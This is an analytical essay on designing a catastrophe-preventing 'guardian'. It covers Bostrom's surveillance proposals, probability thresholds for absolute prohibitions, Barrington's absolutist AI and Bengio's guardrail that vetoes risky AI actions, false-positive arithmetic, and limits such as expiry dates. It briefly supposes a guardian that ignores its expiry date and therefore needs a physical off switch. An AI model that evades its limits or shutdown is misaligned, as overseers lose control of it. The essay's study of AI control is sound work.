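The hidden danger has a partial precedent. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

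A rule that forbids only huge disasters works poorly in these cases. If each homemade bomb kills a million people, 1,200 bombs would kill 1.2 billion. A rule with a threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would permit every bombing if it counted each incident separately, as California's law does. To prevent the combined deaths, a guardian has to stop individual acts that fall far below the threshold.

When small harms add up to a catastrophe, there may be no single act to forbid. For example, a cheap fuel might devastate civilisation if half the world's population used it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1% of annual income might tempt that many people. One household burning the fuel does no noticeable damage, so the guardian would have to ration or ban something that is harmless when only a few people do it.

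### A camera around every neck

Stopping all invention would do so much harm that Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe itself. He doesn't expect much from changing people's motives either. If the number of people willing to destroy civilisation fell by half, the risk from easily made weapons might fall by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons could be powerful enough for one person to do it alone. The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance.

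To show what intensive policing could look like, he describes a system with a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or police unit. At $140 a person each year, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, which by his estimate is less than 1% of world GDP.

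Policing in most but not all countries would not be enough if one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom writes that a state which refused to monitor its people would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if its constitution protected their privacy. An effective global institution could compel such a state to comply. Even a night-watchman singleton, which does little except stop violence, would have to detect violence early enough to stop it.

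Almost everyone would support the prohibition itself. Bostrom argues only for the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and he adds that the supermajority should also hold when domestic stakeholders are weighted by their power. But people who agree that nobody may destroy a city can still disagree about having to wear a camera to help enforce that rule. They agree on which outcome to forbid, but most of the guardian's power comes from its enforcement scope.

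### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if it may be true, we have one considerable reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the objections. These claims fall short of the plea for a police state that critics of surveillance might see in the paper.

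He lists several of those objections himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If the wrong ideology captured a world government, people might never be able to replace it.

A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could in theory build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch it on. One safeguard would be to design the system so that it works only when several independent parties give permission.

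He also discusses locking people up before they act, for example when unreliable indicators suggest more than a 1% chance that someone will try to destroy a city. If everyone jailed had exactly a 1% chance, there would be 99 innocent people for each plotter. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He is predicting how frightened voters would react, not recommending the policy. The prediction is probably right, which is a good reason to settle a guardian's powers before such an attack.

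In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The disagreement matters because, as Bostrom says, the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Bostrom gives no probability, so a guardian's designers would have to choose one.

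### When small risks add up

A guardian cannot wait until a catastrophe is certain, so its rules need a probability trigger. Philosophers have studied a version of this problem for absolute moral prohibitions, such as "never kill an innocent person". Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pressed it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), and Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sorts the possible answers into three:

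- Forbid every act that has any chance of breaking the prohibition. Since anyone who drives to the shops might kill a pedestrian, this forbids nearly everything.
- Forbid only acts that are certain to break it. Almost nothing is certain, so this forbids nearly nothing.
- Set a limit, and forbid acts whose chance of breaking the prohibition is above it. The trouble is that several acts can each stay within the limit and together exceed it.

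Jackson and Smith illustrate the last difficulty with two skiers on a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save them only by shooting the skiers. The marksman may kill a deliberate murderer but never an innocent person, and cannot tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. Suppose the rule allows at most a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so it seems to forbid shooting both.

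Courts face the same difficulty. If every conviction is 99% likely to be correct, 10,000 convictions will put about 100 innocent people in prison. Huemer points out that anyone who thinks knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong seems committed to opposing any effective criminal justice system.

For a guardian the numbers are larger. Suppose its rules allow any experiment with at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and people carry out a million of them, each at the limit and independent of the rest. If p is the risk of each act and n is the number of acts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

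1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and a million experiments are run, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, even if every experiment complies with the rules.

To keep the total chance below 1%, the guardian could cut the limit for each experiment to about one in 100 million. But the right limit depends on how many experiments people will want to do, which nobody knows in advance. The guardian could instead keep the old limit and set a budget for the total risk. The first 10,000 experiments would use up a budget of 1%, and the guardian would then refuse experiments no more dangerous than the ones it had already allowed. Someone would have to decide whether places go to whoever applies first, to the highest bidder or to the most useful research, so a rule meant to forbid only catastrophes would in effect be used to allocate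 science funding.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* adds to the difficulty with a series of cases. In the first, a thousand people each save ten others by taking a separate 1% risk of killing an innocent person. Many would accept every one of these acts, though there is a 99.996% chance that at least one innocent person dies. In the second case, one person takes all thousand risks, and in the third, that person takes them all by pressing a single button. In the last case, the button kills exactly ten people, whose names are known, and saves 10,000. An absolutist who accepts the first case and rejects the last has to say which change between them makes the act wrong.

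Tarsney thinks the least bad answer is to judge each choice separately, even if this permits a thousand small choices and forbids a single choice with the same combined effects. That may suit individuals, who are responsible for their own conduct, but it suits a guardian less well, because the people who write its rules make one choice that covers all million experiments.

Tarsney also shows that a limit need not be arbitrary. In the simplest cases, an absolutist who follows a very weak principle of rational choice must refuse an act once the chance that it is forbidden reaches 50%. Any stricter limit needs a further argument. Tarsney concedes that 50% looks too lax for serious prohibitions, and it would be absurd for human extinction.

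### AI with absolute prohibitions

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that designers should build absolute prohibitions into advanced AI. An AI that concludes it ought to kill millions of people might be right, but it is far more likely to have gone wrong. Suppose people think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI's goals are badly flawed in a way that would lead it to propose mass murder, and a one-in-a-billion chance that mass murder is what they would really want. If the AI then proposes it, the odds are about a million to one that the AI is flawed, so a flat prohibition will almost always improve its behaviour. This is a strong argument for a short list of such prohibitions, even for people who reject absolute prohibitions in ethics.

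Barrington handles risk by having the AI estimate how badly each act can be expected to violate its duties, then round that estimate to the nearest multiple of some number. If it rounds to zero, the AI may weigh the act's advantages and disadvantages as usual. Suppose the AI rounds expected deaths to the nearest 1,000. A car journey with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so it can go ahead. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected death toll of 8,000, so the prohibition applies. This is better than ignoring small probabilities, which would treat the two risks alike.

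But if the AI rounds to the nearest 20,000, the experiment also rounds to zero and may proceed. Barrington says only that the number is "contextually determined". That is fair in a short proof of concept, but a working guardian would need a specific figure. For risks that people split over many acts, Barrington suggests rounding more finely for an agent that has already taken some. This amounts to a lifetime risk budget, and Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the other has used more of their budget.

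Rounding can also reward ignorance. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing would kill Amber but prevent many other deaths; otherwise, it would only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing is acceptable, Ronnie should fire. But if he checked the chamber first, he would never fire, because he would learn that firing was either forbidden or pointless. Barrington argues that this is consistent for an absolutist. It is awkward for a guardian, though, because a laboratory might avoid a safety test if every possible result would stop an experiment that the rules currently allow.

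Barrington suggests dividing an AI into a part that proposes actions and a part that can veto them. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar guardrail in 2024. Before an AI acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. Several theories of how the world works may fit the evidence, so the guardrail looks for one that is both plausible and pessimistic and uses that theory's estimate to guard against overconfidence.

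Suppose one theory puts an experiment's risk at one in a billion and has a 99% chance of being right. A rival theory, with a 1% chance of being right, puts the risk at one in a thousand. The average, weighted by those chances, is about one in 100,000. If the limit is one in 10,000, the average risk is within it, but the risk under the rival theory exceeds it. So somebody has to set the limit and also decide how unlikely a theory must be before the guardrail may ignore it.

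Bengio and colleagues' mathematics does not determine who should make these decisions. A company that earns money from its AI's actions has a reason to set the limit high. A regulator has a reason to set it low, because voters will blame it for a disaster but not for a medicine that nobody developed. The public bears both kinds of loss, but few people have any sense of the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

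### Eight million innocent people

A guardian that watches people rather than experiments also misjudges who is dangerous. Suppose it monitors 8 billion people, of whom 80 are planning a catastrophic attack. If it flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else, it wrongly flags about 8 million people.

| | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | almost 8 billion |
| Flagged | about 79 | about 8 million |
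| Not flagged | about 1 | almost 8 billion |

This would be an extremely accurate system, yet a person it flagged would have only about a one-in-100,000 chance of being a plotter. If each case took one investigator a day, more than 36,000 investigators would need a year to check everyone flagged. These figures cover a single screening. If the system rechecked everyone monthly and made new mistakes each time, it would flag 8 million innocent people every month.

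A 99% chance of catching each plotter would still not be good enough for the worst weapons. With 80 plotters, the chance of catching them all would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If any one of them could kill a billion people, an attack on that scale would be more likely than not. To have a 99% chance of catching all 80, the guardian would have to detect each plotter about 99.99% of the time. Flagging people on weaker evidence would raise detection but, as with DNA orders, would also stop more innocent people.

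A second test helps a great deal. Suppose it clears 99.9% of the innocent people whom the first test flagged and keeps 99% of the plotters. About 8,000 innocent people and 78 plotters would remain, roughly a hundred to one, which is the ratio Bostrom thinks a terrified public would accept. But this only works if the two tests make different mistakes. Both might flag a chemistry teacher who orders unusual reagents and reads about terrorism.

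Mistakes would also fall unevenly. Biologists, people with mental illnesses and members of groups that the police already distrust would probably make up far more than their share of the 8 million. How much this matters depends on what happens to them. A brief question is a nuisance, but someone detained for a month can lose their job.

### Existential risk and the vote

Preventing catastrophe might also conflict with democracy. Rawls asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", an imagined meeting where nobody knows their own wealth, talents, beliefs or generation. He thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that Rawls's own method gives the people in this meeting a significant reason not to insist on equal political liberty.

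The people in the original position do not know which generation they belong to, so they want earlier generations to have protected later ones. Rawls also accepted that meeting basic needs comes before even the basic liberties, because people need food and safety to use their rights, and extinction would end those rights. Porter and Gibbons cite Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is about one in six, and they think the argument would hold even if the risk were much lower.

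They then argue that democracies may be bad at reducing this risk. Most voters have little reason to study complicated dangers, since one vote rarely changes anything, and many choose their political beliefs for comfort or company. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that voters can see soon. Other systems might do better, such as those that choose legislators by lot or give better-informed citizens more influence. So the people in the original position have reason to allow experiments with non-democratic systems, provided those systems respect freedom of conscience and the other basic liberties.

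Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know that any other system would reduce existential risk more than democracy does. They also leave open whether other considerations, such as the self-respect that Rawls thought equal citizenship supports, outweigh theirs. They compare the choice to betting on a lame horse without having seen the rest of the field. The other horses might be worse, but the gambler has reason to doubt that the lame one will win every race.

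The comparison leaves out how hard it may be to reverse the choice. Voters in a democracy can choose another system, but if they give up equal votes, they have to rely on their new rulers to restore them. Porter and Gibbons count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe, so giving up equal votes could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. Their best evidence is also about democracy's faults. They accept that today's democracies may outperform today's non-democracies, most of which are authoritarian, and they hope for liberal alternatives that are still untried on a large scale.

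Still, the argument shows that preventing an outcome everyone condemns can be a reason even against giving people equal votes, which they would need to change the guardian's rules.

### Limiting the guardian

One reply is that a guardian's specification can restrict its means as well as its goals. It might let the guardian delay a shipment or block an AI agent, but never enter a home, detain anyone or read private messages without a court's permission. Barrington's case for absolute prohibitions also applies here. A guardian that concludes it must imprison a million people to save the world has probably made a mistake, so a flat ban on mass imprisonment would usually improve its behaviour.

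Such limits protect privacy but add some risk of catastrophe, because a guardian that may not look inside homes will miss anyone building a weapon in a kitchen. Some people will think the added risk is too high, and others will think the limits should be stricter. But anyone can read a list of things the guardian may never do, and a court can enforce it much more easily than a vague duty to use no more power than necessary.

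Controlling physical chokepoints could reduce the need for mass surveillance. Making a real nuclear weapon still requires plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors can concentrate on a small number of facilities instead of monitoring people's homes. Bostrom suggests similar measures for biology, including background checks for staff in some laboratories and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored providers. He would also speed up protective technologies such as air filters and outbreak monitoring, which do not require anyone to judge people's intentions.

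A guardian raises far fewer false alarms if it monitors only a chokepoint. Suppose 100,000 people can use the most dangerous equipment and one of them is planning an attack. With the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, the guardian would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 8 million. The people monitored also chose a job that they knew involved security checks, unlike the world's population as a whole.

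Bostrom warns that these measures protect against only some dangers and perhaps only for a while. A chokepoint disappears if somebody finds a method that uses common materials. In AI, the large stocks of specialised chips needed to train the most capable models may be a chokepoint, but controlling them does not help much once anyone can download a dangerous model and run it on ordinary machines. If chokepoints fail, people will have to choose between wider surveillance and more risk, though the chokepoints will have delayed that choice by some years.

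Expiry dates could stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. For example, the guardian might lose its authority to inspect laboratories after three years unless a legislature voted to renew it. But legislatures do not always use these votes well. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date would also do little if the guardian could ignore it, so people would need a physical way to switch the guardian off, preferably one that works without its help.

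Years without a disaster would give reviewers very little evidence that the guardian works, as is also true of nuclear deterrence. If the risk were 1% a year, the world would have about a 90% chance of a safe decade without a guardian. Reviewers would learn more by checking how many of the people and experiments the guardian had stopped were really dangerous. They could also test it with staged plots, as airports test their screeners with fake bombs.
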